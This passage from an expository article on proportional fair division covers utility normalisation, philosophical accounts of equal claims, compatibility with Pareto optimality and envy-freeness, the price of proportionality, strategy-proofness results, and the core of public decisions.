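| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Perles–Maschler | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Everyone gets at least half in each of them, so choosing one requires a further condition. In 1983 the economist Hervé Moulin showed that Nash's solution, which maximises the product of the bargainers' gains, is the only one that satisfies both midpoint domination and Nash's axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives. That axiom requires the choice to stay the same when unchosen options are removed.

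### When half the good is not worth half

If an agent's values are additive, n parts that she considers equal are each worth 1/n of the whole to her. The general definition does not assume additivity, and without it, equal parts of a good can each be worth more or less than 1/n of the whole.

Suppose two agents share a uniform, divisible good, and an agent with a fraction x of it has utility √x. The whole good is worth 1 to each. An equal split gives each √(1/2), or about 0.71, which is more than the required 0.5. A quarter of the good would be enough, because √(1/4) = 1/2. The requirement becomes very weak for larger groups. Among ten such agents, each needs only 1/100 of the good, so one of them could take 91% of it without violating anyone's guarantee.

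Now suppose that both agents have utility x². An equal split gives each only 1/4. An agent needs about 71% of the good to reach 1/2, so no division can give both agents 1/2. The utility set is a curve that lies below the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it is not upper convex. A coin flip for the whole good gives each agent an expected utility of 1/2. The two heirs who want square houses can also get an expected utility of 1/2 each by flipping a coin for the whole plot.

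If one agent has utility √x and the other x², giving the first a quarter of the good and the second three quarters is proportional, because their utilities are 1/2 and 9/16 and each agent is guaranteed at least 1/2. A fifty-fifty split is not proportional, because the second agent's utility is only 1/4.

The utility functions √x and x² rank amounts of the good in the same way, since more is always better. Applying the criterion therefore requires more than the agents' rankings of the outcomes. If the agents maximise expected utility, the extra information comes from their attitudes to risk. An agent with utility √x values a quarter of the good for certain as much as an even chance of getting all or nothing, while an agent with utility x² would need about 71% for certain to give up the same gamble. The criterion can then be stated without numerical utilities. Each agent should like the outcome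 at least as much as a 1/n chance of her favourite outcome and otherwise nothing.

### Where the zero lies

Multiplying an agent's utilities by a positive constant doesn't affect proportionality, because it multiplies both sides of her inequality, but adding a constant can. Suppose two agents choose between two outcomes, with utilities (1, 0) and (0, 1). Neither outcome is proportional, and the only lottery that gives each agent half her maximum utility is a fair coin flip. If we add 10 to every number, the utilities become (11, 10) and (10, 11). Each agent now needs only 5.5, so both outcomes and every lottery over them are proportional, even though both sets of numbers represent the same preferences in expected utility theory.

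The cake model avoids the problem because receiving no cake is both a natural zero and the worst that can happen to an agent. Elections usually have no such point, and neither do chores, where utilities are negative. Aziz and colleagues consider two agents who have to divide two chores. The first agent's utility falls by 1 for each chore she does, and the second does not mind them. The first agent's best achievable utility is 0, and half of 0 is 0, so the criterion would require that she do neither chore. If there were twenty agents who all disliked chores, each would have to get a utility of 0, so nobody could do any.

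Aziz and colleagues solve this by measuring gains from the agent's worst outcome. Let uᵢᵐⁱⁿ and uᵢᵐᵃˣ be her lowest and highest achievable utilities. Her general fair share is

uᵢᵐⁱⁿ + (1/n) × (uᵢᵐᵃˣ − uᵢᵐⁱⁿ),

and the outcome has to give her at least that much. With the chores, the first agent's worst outcome is −2 and her best is 0, so her general fair share is −1, and each agent can do one chore. With utilities of 10 and 11, both agents need 10.5, and only the coin flip satisfies both. Adding a constant to an agent's utilities now raises her share by the same constant, so it has no effect on which outcomes pass.

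Random dictatorship still gives each agent at least her general fair share, because she gets her best outcome with probability 1/n and at least her worst otherwise. Ebadian and colleagues note that any method of achieving the ordinary guarantee also achieves the general one if we first subtract each agent's worst utility from all her utilities. When utilities cannot be negative, the general guarantee is at least as strict as the ordinary one.

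With this repair, terrible options affect the fair share even if nobody would choose them. Suppose we add an outcome that both agents value at 0 to the example with utilities of 10 and 11. Each agent's general fair share falls from 10.5 to 5.5, so either agent's favourite again gives both agents at least their share. O should therefore contain only outcomes that the group might seriously choose.

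Another possibility is to compare the outcome with what would happen without an agreement. Babaioff and Feige (2019), in *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare*, argue that fairness can only be defined rigorously relative to a reference point. Theirs is a lottery over the alternatives, and they require that nobody do worse than under it. In one version of their example, three students rent a flat with three rooms and can pay each other compensation. If they chose rooms in random order, two of them would each get an expected value of 0.50. Under a set of payments that makes the allocation envy-free, those two each get only 0.43, while the third student's value rises from 0.60 to 0.83. The two students are therefore worse off than under the lottery, even though all three get more than a third of what their favourite room is worth to them.

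### The case for equal claims

The moral idea behind the guarantee in cake division is that each agent has a claim to 1/n of the good. In a public decision, each agent can claim 1/n of the say, such as control over 1/n of the budget or a 1/n chance to decide. If she uses this for her favourite outcome, she gets 1/n of her best achievable utility even if the others use theirs for things worthless to her. The argument assumes that agents have equal claims, that each agent's own valuation determines what a share is worth, and that there is no need to compare utilities between agents.

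In the philosopher John Broome's influential account, set out in his essay "Fairness" (1990), a claim is a reason to give someone a good that is also a duty owed to that person. On this account, fairness requires that claims be satisfied in proportion to their strength. Broome cautions, in a passage Wintein quotes, that "proportion" should not be taken too precisely, but he holds that equal claims require equal satisfaction. If three heirs have equal claims to an estate, it would be unfair to satisfy one heir's claim more than the others'.

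This does not yet give anyone a third of the estate. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that Broome thinks of fairness as purely comparative. On this view, three heirs who all get nothing have been treated with perfect fairness. The outcome is wrong because it leaves their claims unsatisfied, but Broome treats the duty to satisfy claims as a separate part of morality. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, include this duty in fairness itself. In their theory, a group can have a claim to a good that requires full satisfaction, while its members' individual claims determine how to divide it. If n heirs are together owed the whole estate and have equal claims to it, each is due 1/n of it.

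Broome's principle is also stricter than the 1/n guarantee. Ada and Ben, who value chocolate and vanilla differently, can divide their cake so that she gets 4/5 of its value to her and he gets 3/5 of its value to him. Both get more than half, but their equal claims are not equally satisfied. If Ada gives Ben a sixth of the chocolate, each has 2/3 by their own valuation. The 1/n guarantee allows both divisions because it only sets a minimum.

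Broome also doesn't think that a lottery is as good as a division. If two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, an equal chance is a partial substitute for equal satisfaction. It is fairer than simply choosing one of them, but one claim still goes unsatisfied. Piller imagines children who cannot agree on a Sunday outing and would rather stay at home than see a sibling win the draw. On Broome's theory, their objection has some merit. Random dictatorship gives everyone 1/n in expectation, but some agents may have nothing after the draw.

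Claims are often unequal. In an example from Wintein and Heilmann, Anna works on a joint project one day a week and Beta works on it three days a week. The project is worth 20. An equal split would give each of them 10, but giving Anna 5 and Beta 15 seems fairer.

The criterion can accommodate this by replacing 1/n with weights. Give each agent a weight wᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and require

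uᵢ(o) ≥ wᵢ × uᵢ(o′) for every agent i and every outcome o′ in O.

The existence proof still works if the agents draw lots with probabilities w₁, …, wₙ instead of 1/n, or take the corresponding weighted average of their favourite utility vectors. Cake-cutting procedures can also handle rational weights. If Anna has weight 1/4 and Beta has weight 3/4, they can run a procedure for four agents, with Beta playing three of them. Beta then gets three pieces worth at least 1/4 each to her, so at least 3/4 in total.

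Weights work less well for debts. In Wintein and Heilmann's example, Romeo owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40 left. Weights of 1/4 and 3/4 give Abram 10 and Benvolio 30, which is half of what each is owed. But if Romeo had 100, the same weights would entitle Abram to 25, more than the 20 he is owed. The weighted criterion suits joint owners, whose claims have no upper limit of their own.

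The criterion does not supply the weights. Some philosophers have objected to Broome's use of weighted lotteries, arguing that the weights are almost impossible to calculate. Sharadin (2016) defends the lotteries in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*. But the difficulty of calculating weights is also a practical argument for equal shares, because people who cannot agree on how much stronger one claim is than another may still agree to treat them as equal.

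### The agent's own valuation

If each agent judges her share by her own values, nobody has to appoint an appraiser, and no agent can say that she received less than 1/n by a standard she accepts. The objection is that people's tastes may be a poor guide to what they are due.

In the earlier example of agents with utilities √x and x², the second agent's tastes are expensive in the sense that she gets little out of the good unless she has most of it. A fifty-fifty split leaves her below her guarantee, so the first agent has to give up part of her half. Moulin asks who should get the bigger share in such cases. His general principle, set out in *Fair Division of Manna* (2016), is that society should compensate people for differences they are not responsible for, and reward or penalise them for differences they are responsible for. If the second agent has cultivated her taste, she seems to have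 no right to part of the first agent's half.

One reply is that the first agent loses nothing by her own standard. She values a quarter of the good as much as a coin flip for all of it, and the coin flip treats both agents alike. But this means that a cautious agent is entitled to less than a bold one, which not everyone will accept. A simple alternative for a uniform good is to guarantee each agent at least the utility she would get from 1/n of the good itself. If two agents both want more, only the fifty-fifty split satisfies this. The guarantee gives the same result as the 1/n criterion when utility is proportional to quantity, but it does not directly apply to a cake whose parts differ or to a choice between candidates, where there is no obvious equal split.

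Adapted tastes create the opposite problem. Suppose a daughter grew up being told that the good fields are for her brothers, and learned to care only about a stony plot by the house. To her, that plot holds all the estate's value, so any division that gives her a third of the plot satisfies her guarantee. Proportionality is therefore met even though something has gone wrong. The same objection applies to envy-freeness and Pareto optimality, which also rely on the agents' preferences. An outsider could value the land on her behalf, but that would impose someone else's view of what is good for her, and Steinhaus wanted a method that needed no outsider. A less intrusive remedy is to give her better information and more time before she states her values. If her tastes stay the same, respecting them may still be better than overruling them, but the guarantee is weak evidence that she has been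 treated well.

### No comparison between people

As in the cake model, the criterion compares each agent's utility only with other utilities of her own. An example of Weinstein and Zeckhauser shows the difference this makes. Two people value five goods as follows:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 | Good 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 250 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 140 |

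A rule that maximises the sum of utilities gives goods 2, 3 and 4 to A, good 5 to B, and good 1 to either of them. The 1/n criterion entitles A to 125 and B to 70, but B gets at most 60 under this rule. If B multiplied all her numbers by ten, the sum rule would give her everything, while the criterion would still entitle her to half of her total. The agents can also divide the surplus without a common unit, and Weinstein and Zeckhauser suggest doing so by maximising the smallest fraction of their own total that anyone receives. If the agents can draw lots for a good, each of them can get about 60% of her total.

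But the criterion ignores need. Moulin, in *Fair Distribution*, describes a compensation principle under which people with a handicap should get more resources to reach the same level of some important good, such as access to transport. A function uᵢ turns person i's resources yᵢ into a level vᵢ = uᵢ(yᵢ), and the aim is to make those levels equal. Suppose two people share a travel fund of 100 euros. One can take the bus for 1 euro a trip, and the other uses a wheelchair and needs a taxi that costs 4 euros a trip. If the first gets 20 euros and the second 80, each can make 20 trips. But the whole fund would buy the first person 100 trips, so 20 trips are only a fifth of her best achievable utility. The criterion entitles her to half, which takes 50 euros, so it rules out the compensating division.

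Supporters of the 1/n guarantee can reply that need is a source of claims, as Broome allows. The wheelchair user then has the stronger claim, and weights of 1/5 and 4/5 lead to the division into 20 and 80 euros. This is a good answer, but setting the weights requires comparing the two people's needs, so the guarantee loses the advantage of avoiding comparisons.

Moulin lists four classic principles of distributive justice: compensation, reward, exogenous rights and fitness. The equal 1/n guarantee fits best under exogenous rights, which people hold regardless of their needs or contributions, like the right to one vote each. Such rights may not always prevail, however. Piller points out that on Broome's view benefits can outweigh fairness. If a doctor can save either one patient or two others, all with equal claims, the only perfectly fair course is to save nobody, but the doctor should still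 save someone.

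## Proportionality and Pareto optimality

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no feasible outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off. This rules out waste but does not guarantee anyone a minimum share. Suppose Ada values both flavours of a cake and receives all of it. Any change that gives Ben some cake makes Ada worse off, so the division is Pareto-optimal, even though Ben gets nothing.

A proportional division can be wasteful. Suppose one agent likes only chocolate and another only vanilla, and they cut a half-chocolate, half-vanilla cake into two pieces with equal amounts of both flavours. Each gets 1/2, which satisfies the criterion, but if they traded flavours, each would get 1. Cut and choose can produce this result, because a cutter who likes only chocolate is content with any cut that splits the chocolate evenly. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, in *The efficiency of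 fair division*, observe that most known procedures do not guarantee Pareto optimality, and suspect the reason is that they collect too little information about the agents' values.

Random dictatorship can also give everyone less utility than they could have. Suppose two friends are choosing among three restaurants, and their utilities are (1, 0) for the first restaurant, (0, 1) for the second and (0.9, 0.9) for the third. If they draw lots between their favourites, each has an expected utility of 0.5. This is proportional, but both would prefer the third restaurant. Random dictatorship never selects it, because it is nobody's favourite.

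### Removing the waste

Proportionality and Pareto optimality are compatible, because proportionality only requires each agent's own utility to reach a minimum. A Pareto improvement benefits someone and harms nobody, so it keeps a proportional outcome proportional, as when the two neighbours pooled and redivided their land.

This suggests starting with any proportional outcome and improving it until no improvement is left. The difficulty is that the improvements might go on forever. If the utility set U is compact and at least one proportional outcome exists, we can avoid this by going straight to the end:

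1. Let P be the set of all vectors in U that give every agent at least 1/n of her best achievable utility. P is compact as well, because it contains its own boundary.
2. Some vector x in P therefore has the highest total utility of all vectors in P.
3. Suppose some vector y in U gave everyone at least as much as x and someone more. Then y would meet every floor, so it would be in P, and its total would be higher than that of x. This contradicts step 2, so no such y exists and x is Pareto-optimal.

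The argument does not require upper convexity, which only helps to show that a proportional outcome exists. So if a finite list of outcomes contains a proportional one, it also contains one that is both proportional and Pareto-optimal. Any weighted sum with positive weights can replace the total in the argument, and different weights can lead to different outcomes.

Cakes usually have many such outcomes. As LiCalzi and Nicolò (2005) explain in *Efficient Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations over a Single Good*, if the agents agree on which parts are worthless, a division is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the utilities. Ada values the chocolate at 4/5 and the vanilla at 1/5, while Ben values them at 2/5 and 3/5. If Ada's weight is w and Ben's is 1 − w, the weighted sum is highest when Ada gets the chocolate for any w above 1/3 and the vanilla for any w above 3/4.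 At exactly 1/3 or 3/4, they can split the flavour in question in any way. Ada therefore gets vanilla in a Pareto-optimal division only if she already has all the chocolate. The proportional ones run from the first row of this table, through the second, to the third:

| Ada's share | Ada's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5/8 of the chocolate | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| All the chocolate | 4/5 | 3/5 |
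| All the chocolate and 1/6 of the vanilla | 5/6 | 1/2 |

Ada and Ben disagree about which of these is best. LiCalzi and Nicolò point out that a cutter who knows the other agent's values can obtain her favourite among the Pareto-optimal envy-free divisions, so the agents may end up disagreeing about who cuts. A neutral choice is the Pareto-optimal division that gives both the same utility, which is 2/3 each here. LiCalzi and Nicolò show that such a division always exists if the agents agree on which parts are worthless. If they do not, equality can be wasteful. When two agents like only chocolate and a third likes only vanilla, the highest equal utility is 1/2, but the third agent could have all the vanilla without reducing the others' utility.

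### Envy-freeness and Weller's theorem

A Pareto improvement preserves proportionality but can create envy. Suppose Cora and Carl like only chocolate, Vera likes only vanilla, and each of them has a third of both flavours. Nobody envies anybody. If Cora gives Vera her vanilla in exchange for Vera's chocolate, Cora has 2/3 of the chocolate, Vera has 2/3 of the vanilla, and Carl still has 1/3 of each. Nobody is worse off, but Carl now envies Cora.

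The proof for proportionality therefore does not work for envy-freeness. If we choose the envy-free division with the highest total utility, there may be a better division that is not envy-free. This is because, as Ebadian and colleagues note, utilities alone do not determine whether a division is envy-free. Suppose Cora has a third of the chocolate and two thirds of the vanilla, Vera has a third of each, and Carl has a third of the chocolate. Everyone's utility is 1/3, just as in the equal split, but Vera envies Cora.

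Dietrich Weller proved in 1985 that a cake can nevertheless always be divided in a way that is both envy-free and Pareto-optimal. In his proof, every part of the cake has a price, and each agent gets a budget of 1 and spends all of it on the parts that give her the most value for money. Weller showed that at some prices the agents together buy exactly the whole cake. In the example, the chocolate costs 2 and the vanilla 1, so Cora and Carl each buy half the chocolate and Vera buys all the vanilla. Their utilities are 1/2, 1/2 and 1.

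No agent envies another at such prices, because every share costs 1 and each agent could have bought any of them. The division is also Pareto optimal. Each agent gets the most value possible for her money, so any share she values at least as much as her own costs at least 1, and any share she values more costs more than 1. If another division made someone better off and nobody worse off, its n shares would cost more than n in total, which is impossible because the whole cake costs n.

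LiCalzi and Nicolò credit Weller with a slightly weaker result, in which no other division makes everyone better off. This property is equivalent to Pareto optimality if the agents agree on which parts are worthless. Ebadian and colleagues confirm with an elementary proof that divisions maximising the product of the agents' utilities, known as the Nash welfare, are envy-free and Pareto-optimal without this condition.

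Weller's division may give an agent many separate pieces. Bhattacharya and Khare (2026), in *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents*, consider agents who must each get a single interval and who value every part of the cake. An envy-free division is then Pareto-optimal among the divisions into intervals. A proportional division may not be Pareto-optimal, because two of three agents may each value their own interval at 1/3 or more and still prefer to swap.

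### More than 1/n for everyone

In a 1948 note, Steinhaus restated Knaster's result that everyone can get more than 1/n when agents' values differ, and wrote that it "disproves the common opinion" that such differences make fair division difficult. If all agents have the same values, their utilities add up to at most 1, so at least one agent gets 1/n or less.

Dubins and Spanier derived the general result in 1961 from the convexity theorem behind Neyman's result, which lets us average the utility vectors of several divisions. Suppose agent 1 values some part X more than agent 2 does, so that v₁(X) > v₂(X). If agent 1 gets X and agent 2 gets the rest, their utilities add up to

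v₁(X) + 1 − v₂(X) > 1.

We can average this division with one that gives everything to whichever of agents 1 and 2 has less, so that both have the same utility, above 1/2. The other n − 2 agents still have nothing, so we average again, including the divisions that give the whole cake to one of them. If each of these divisions gets a weight slightly above 1/n, the weight left for the first average is slightly below 2/n. Agents 1 and 2 each had more than 1/2, so they can still end up with more than 1/n.

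Ada and Ben illustrate the last step. If Ada gets the chocolate and Ben gets the vanilla, their utilities are 4/5 and 3/5. Suppose a third heir arrives who, like them, values equal amounts of the same flavour equally. Ada keeps 3/5 of the chocolate, Ben keeps 3/5 of the vanilla, and the newcomer gets 2/5 of each flavour. Their utilities are 0.48, 0.36 and 0.40, all above 1/3. The newcomer's utility is 0.40 however he values the two flavours, even if his tastes are the same as Ada's.

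The convexity theorem shows only that a suitable division exists. Douglas Woodall published an algorithm for finding one in 1986. It starts from a part of the cake that two agents are known to value differently, such as the chocolate in the example:

1. Choose a fraction between the two values. Between Ben's 2/5 and Ada's 4/5, we can take 3/5.
2. Ada, who values the chocolate more, cuts it into three pieces she finds equally good and the vanilla into two. Each chocolate piece is worth 4/15 to her, which is more than 1/5, and each vanilla piece is worth 1/10, which is less than 1/5.
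3. The three chocolate pieces are worth 2/5 to Ben in total, so he values at least one of them at 2/15 or less. He also values at least one vanilla piece at 3/10 or more. Ada gets that chocolate piece and Ben gets that vanilla piece.
4. They cut and choose to divide the rest. Ada values the rest at 19/30, so she gets at least 19/60 from it and 7/12 overall. Ben gets at least 7/12 too.

Both end up above 1/2 because each gets a piece they value at more than 1/5 and gives up one they value at less than 1/5. To add another agent, Woodall's method lets the newcomer take part of each person's share. If Ada and Ben have 7/12 each, each cuts their share into five pieces they value equally, and the newcomer takes the two he likes best from each share. By his own valuation, he gets at least 2/5 of each share and therefore of the whole cake. Ada and Ben each keep 3/5 of 7/12, or 0.35, which is still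 more than 1/3.

The surplus can disappear if every agent must get a single interval. Suppose one agent values the whole interval from 0 to 1 evenly and another values only the middle third, also evenly. A cut at 1/2 gives two pieces that both agents value equally, and any other cut leaves whoever gets the smaller piece with less than half, so a proportional division gives each exactly 1/2. If agents can get several pieces, the second can take the middle third and the first the two ends, which gives them 1 and 2/3.

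### The price of proportionality

A division that gives everyone at least 1/n may have a lower total utility than one that doesn't. Caragiannis and colleagues define the price of proportionality as the highest total utility of any division, divided by the highest total utility of any proportional division. They set each agent's value for the whole cake to 1. For two agents, the price is at most 8 − 4√3 (about 1.072). Their worst case is a cake with two parts, A and B. The first agent values only A, and the second values A at about 0.73 and B at about 0.27.

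Total utility is highest, at about 1.27, if the first agent gets A and the second gets B. But proportionality requires the second agent to have a utility of at least 0.5, so she must also get nearly a third of A. This lowers the first agent's utility from 1 to 0.68 and the total to 1.18. The loss is about 6.7%, which is the most that proportionality can reduce the total when there are two agents.

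The loss is much larger for large groups. Suppose 100 agents share ten goods that they can divide in any way. The first ten agents each want a single, different good, while the other 90 value all ten goods equally, at 1/10 each. If the first ten agents each get the good they want, the total value is 10. But proportionality requires that the other 90 get at least 1/100 each, which adds up to 0.9 and takes nine of the ten goods. The first ten share what is left, which is worth 1 to them in total. The best proportional division has a total value of 1.9, which is 81% less than 10.

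Caragiannis and colleagues showed that the price grows in proportion to √n. They also calculated it for goods that cannot be split, counting only cases in which a proportional division exists, and for chores, where the price compares total burdens:

| What the agents divide | Price for 2 agents | Price for n agents |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible goods | about 1.072 | on the order of √n |
| Indivisible goods | 1.5 | n − 1 + 1/n |
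| Divisible chores | 1.125 | on the order of n |
| Indivisible chores | 2 | n |

Some stricter standards have a higher price of fairness than proportionality. Requiring everyone's utility to be equal, for example, has a price on the order of n for divisible goods. Caragiannis and colleagues left the price of envy-freeness open, and Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis later showed that it is on the order of √n, according to *Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2020). The price of envy-freeness is therefore no higher than that of proportionality, up to a constant factor.

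Bertsimas and his co-authors introduced the term "price of fairness" in 2011 for the share of the highest total that a fair outcome loses. One of the outcomes they studied is the one that maximises the product of the utilities. It is called "proportionally fair", which is a stronger criterion than proportionality. If the utility set is convex and compact and everyone has the same best achievable utility, this outcome loses at most

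1 − (2√n − 1)/n

of the highest total. For 100 agents, that is 81%. Since a proportionally fair outcome is always proportional, the best proportional outcome loses no more than this, so the example with ten goods is the worst possible case for 100 agents. For two agents the formula gives 8.6%, and *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) lowers this to 6.7%, the same as the worst-case loss from proportionality.

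*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* also considers agents whose best achievable utilities differ. This matters when the utilities have a common unit, such as money or years of life gained from a transplant. The loss in total utility is greatest when one agent could gain a great deal and everyone else very little. Suppose ten agents share a uniform good that is worth 1,000 to the first and 1 to each of the others. Giving it all to the first agent produces a total utility of 1,000. The other nine are each entitled to a tenth of the good, so the best proportional division produces 100.9, a loss of about 90%.

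These losses may or may not be a reason to reject proportionality, depending on whether it is meaningful to add up different people's utilities. If the utilities only represent each person's own preferences, setting each agent's highest utility to 1 is a convention, and a loss of 81% depends on it. If they measure years of life, a loss of this size is a serious objection. The figures are also worst cases, and they assume that the agents find the best proportional division. A poor procedure can lose more, like the mixed halves that gave two agents a total of 1 when they could have had 2.

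### Honest reports

Finding a division that is both proportional and Pareto-optimal requires knowing the agents' values, and agents may lie about them. A rule is strategy-proof if no agent can gain by misreporting her preferences. For a large class of decisions, no strategy-proof rule is Pareto-optimal and also gives everyone a minimum share.

In the best-known model, a group spends a budget on public projects. Each agent approves some of the projects, and her utility is the fraction of the budget spent on those projects. Each agent's highest possible utility is 1, so the 1/n guarantee requires that, for each agent, at least 1/n of the budget go to projects she approves.

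Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, compare three rules. The utilitarian rule spends everything on the project with the most approvals. The conditional utilitarian rule gives each agent control of 1/n of the budget and spends it on whichever of her approved projects has the most approvals, split equally if there is a tie. The Nash rule maximises the product of the utilities. With four projects and five agents, the rules produce these utilities:

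| Projects the agent approves | Utilitarian | Conditional utilitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| a, c | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| a, d | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| b, c | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| b, d | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Each rule has two of the three properties:

- The utilitarian rule is strategy-proof and Pareto-optimal, but it can leave some agents with nothing.
- The conditional utilitarian rule is strategy-proof and guarantees 1/n, but it can be wasteful. Here it spends 60% on a, 20% on b and 10% each on c and d. Spending 70% on a and 30% on b would be better for the first agent and no worse for the others.
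- The Nash rule is Pareto-optimal and guarantees 1/n, but agents can sometimes gain by lying.

No rule can be Pareto optimal and strategyproof and also guarantee every agent a utility of at least 1/n. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong proved this in *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences* (2003, journal version 2005) for rules that treat all agents alike and all projects alike, with at least five agents and 17 projects. They conjectured that the conflict remains even if the rule only has to give every agent more than zero. Brandl and colleagues give a short proof of this conjecture for rules with the same symmetry and only four projects.

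Suppose Fay approves {a, b}, and the other four agents approve {a}, {a, c}, {a, d} and {b, c}. Swapping b and c leaves the same five approval sets, so b and c must receive the same amount. The agent who approves {b, c} must get something, so both projects receive money. Fay does not approve c, so her utility is less than 1.

Suppose Fay claims to approve b and d instead. The reports are then the same as in the table, where c and d are interchangeable and must receive the same amount. If that amount were more than zero, moving the money from c to a and from d to b would benefit the agent who approves only a and, by their reports, leave the other four no better or worse off. A Pareto-optimal rule therefore spends nothing on c and d. The whole budget goes to a and b, the two projects Fay really approves, so her lie raises her utility to 1. Under the Nash rule, she would have got about 0.87 by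 reporting honestly.

In *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences*, Duddy (2015) had already shown that symmetric rules can combine a guarantee to subgroups with the other two properties only if there are at most four agents or at most three outcomes. In 2021 Brandl and colleagues proved the conjecture of 2005 without any symmetry assumption, for at least six agents and four projects. They used a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a long list of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. Whether a distribution is Pareto-optimal depends only on which projects receive money, so the solver did not need to consider exact amounts. The resulting proof goes through 386 combinations of reports. It excludes even rules that prevent only the most profitable lies, those that take an agent from nothing to something or from less than the whole budget to all of it.

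These results show that an agent can sometimes gain by lying, but not that people will often find a lie that helps them. Fay has to know what the other four report, and if she is wrong, she may move money to a project she does not care about. The Nash rule also limits the gain, since no agent can more than double her utility by lying.

Another option is to exclude people from projects they claim not to approve, as a town could do with a swimming pool but not with clean air. *Fair mixing* (2017) shows that no one can then gain by lying under the egalitarian rule, which makes the lowest utility as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. The rule is Pareto-optimal and guarantees everyone at least 1/n. It gives Fay 0.75 if she is honest. If she reports b and d, half the budget goes to a, which she can no longer use, so she gets only 0.5. However, the rule treats any number of agents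 with identical preferences as one person, so large groups may find it unfair.

In cake cutting, truthfulness conflicts with the 1/n guarantee even if waste is allowed. *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* proves that no deterministic strategy-proof rule always gives two agents a proportional division, even if they value every part of the cake and their values change only at finitely many points. Bhattacharya and Khare consider two agents who must each get an interval. They show that a strategy-proof, envy-free and Pareto-optimal rule exists only if the agents' possible preferences have at most two different balanced cuts in total, where an agent's balanced cut is the point at which she finds the left and right pieces equally good.

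When there are only two possible balanced cuts, the cutter in cut and choose gains nothing by lying. Suppose her balanced cut can only be at 0.4 or 0.6, and it is at 0.4. If she is honest, she gets [0, 0.4], which she values as much as [0.4, 1]. If she claims that it is at 0.6, she gets [0.6, 1], which she values less. With a third possible cut, Bhattacharya and Khare construct a sequence of reports that ends with an agent who gains by lying.

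Another restriction on the agents' values can remove the conflict. If each agent values some parts of the cake evenly and the rest not at all, a rule published by Chen, Lai, Parkes and Procaccia in 2013 is strategy-proof, envy-free and Pareto-optimal. The rule may give an agent several separate pieces.

Random assignment also helps, but only with fairness and honesty. Suppose a computer uses the agents' reports to find a Neyman division, in which every agent values every piece at 1/n, and then assigns the pieces at random. An agent's expected utility is 1/n whatever she reports, so she has no reason to lie, and if she is honest she gets 1/n for certain. But if everyone is honest, nobody gets more than 1/n, so the agents lose all the surplus their different tastes would have allowed.

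## The core: the same guarantee for every group

In the earlier example of a town of ten split evenly between projects A and B, a lottery with a 90% chance of A is proportional. It is also Pareto-optimal, because any change in the odds would hurt five people. Proportionality gives a guarantee to single inhabitants and Pareto optimality only to the town as a whole, while the core gives one to groups of every size.

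An outcome o is in the core if no group S of agents and no feasible outcome o′ satisfy

(|S|/n) × uᵢ(o′) ≥ uᵢ(o) for every agent i in S,

with a strict inequality for at least one of them. Here |S| is the number of agents in the group. A group that can find such an outcome o′ is a blocking coalition. Its members multiply their utility from o′ by the group's share of the population, and even then none of them does worse than under o and at least one does better.

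In the town, the five who want B would each get a utility of 1 if the town chose B for certain. Half of that, 1/2, is more than the 1/10 they get from the lottery, so they block it. The supporters of A would likewise block any lottery that gives A less than an even chance, so only a fair coin flip is in the core.

The factor |S|/n makes a group's claim proportional to its size. Without it, a single agent could block every outcome except her favourite.

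A group can block only if none of its members would lose, so one member who is already satisfied can stop it. The others can then leave her out and make a slightly smaller claim. Suppose ten of 20 residents want only a library, nine want only a park, and one likes both. The last resident is happy with either, so the ten who like the park cannot block as a group. The nine who want only the park can block if its chance of being chosen is below 9/20. Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018) point out in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* that pleasing one member of a group and ignoring the rest is therefore not enough to prevent blocking.

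### From traders to town budgets

The economist Francis Edgeworth described the idea in 1881 for people who trade goods. Each trader arrives with some goods, and a group can reject a deal if its members would do better by trading only among themselves. The core is the set of deals that no group would reject. According to HET Website's *Lloyd S. Shapley*, Shapley introduced the core into game theory in 1953, alongside Donald Gillies. In *The Core of an N Person Game* (1967), Herbert Scarf recommended this kind of game theory as a more flexible way to study distribution than the competitive model, in which consumers and producers respond to prices.

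Duncan Foley extended the core to public goods, which serve many people at once. *Lindahl's Solution and the Core of an Economy with Public Goods* (Foley, 1970) shows that the core contains every Lindahl equilibrium, in which each agent faces personal prices and all agents choose the same public outcome.

In *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016) studied participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend some public money. Residents don't own parts of the budget the way traders own the goods they bring to a market, so they gave each resident an equal share. If the budget is B, a group S controls (|S|/n) × B, and it can object if it could use that sum to make all its members better off. A single resident can therefore object if she could do better with B/n.

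Their definition requires every member of the group to gain, not just one. This makes it harder for groups to object, so the "weak core" can contain wasteful outcomes. Suppose Ann is happy with either of two meeting places and Bob likes only the second. A fair coin flip gives Ann 1 and Bob 1/2. Choosing the second place for certain would be better for Bob and no worse for Ann, but the coin flip is still in the weak core because Ann cannot gain. Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues note in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (2026) that Foley's theorem was also about the weak core, although the stronger version holds too if agents choose a lottery and care only about expected utility.

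### One agent, two agents, everyone

Every core outcome is proportional and Pareto-optimal. Both proofs consist of choosing a particular group:

- **Let S be a single agent i.** Then |S|/n is 1/n, and the only inequality has to be strict. Since i cannot block o, no outcome o′ satisfies (1/n) × uᵢ(o′) > uᵢ(o). So uᵢ(o) is at least 1/n of her utility from any outcome, including her favourite. This holds for every agent, so o is proportional.
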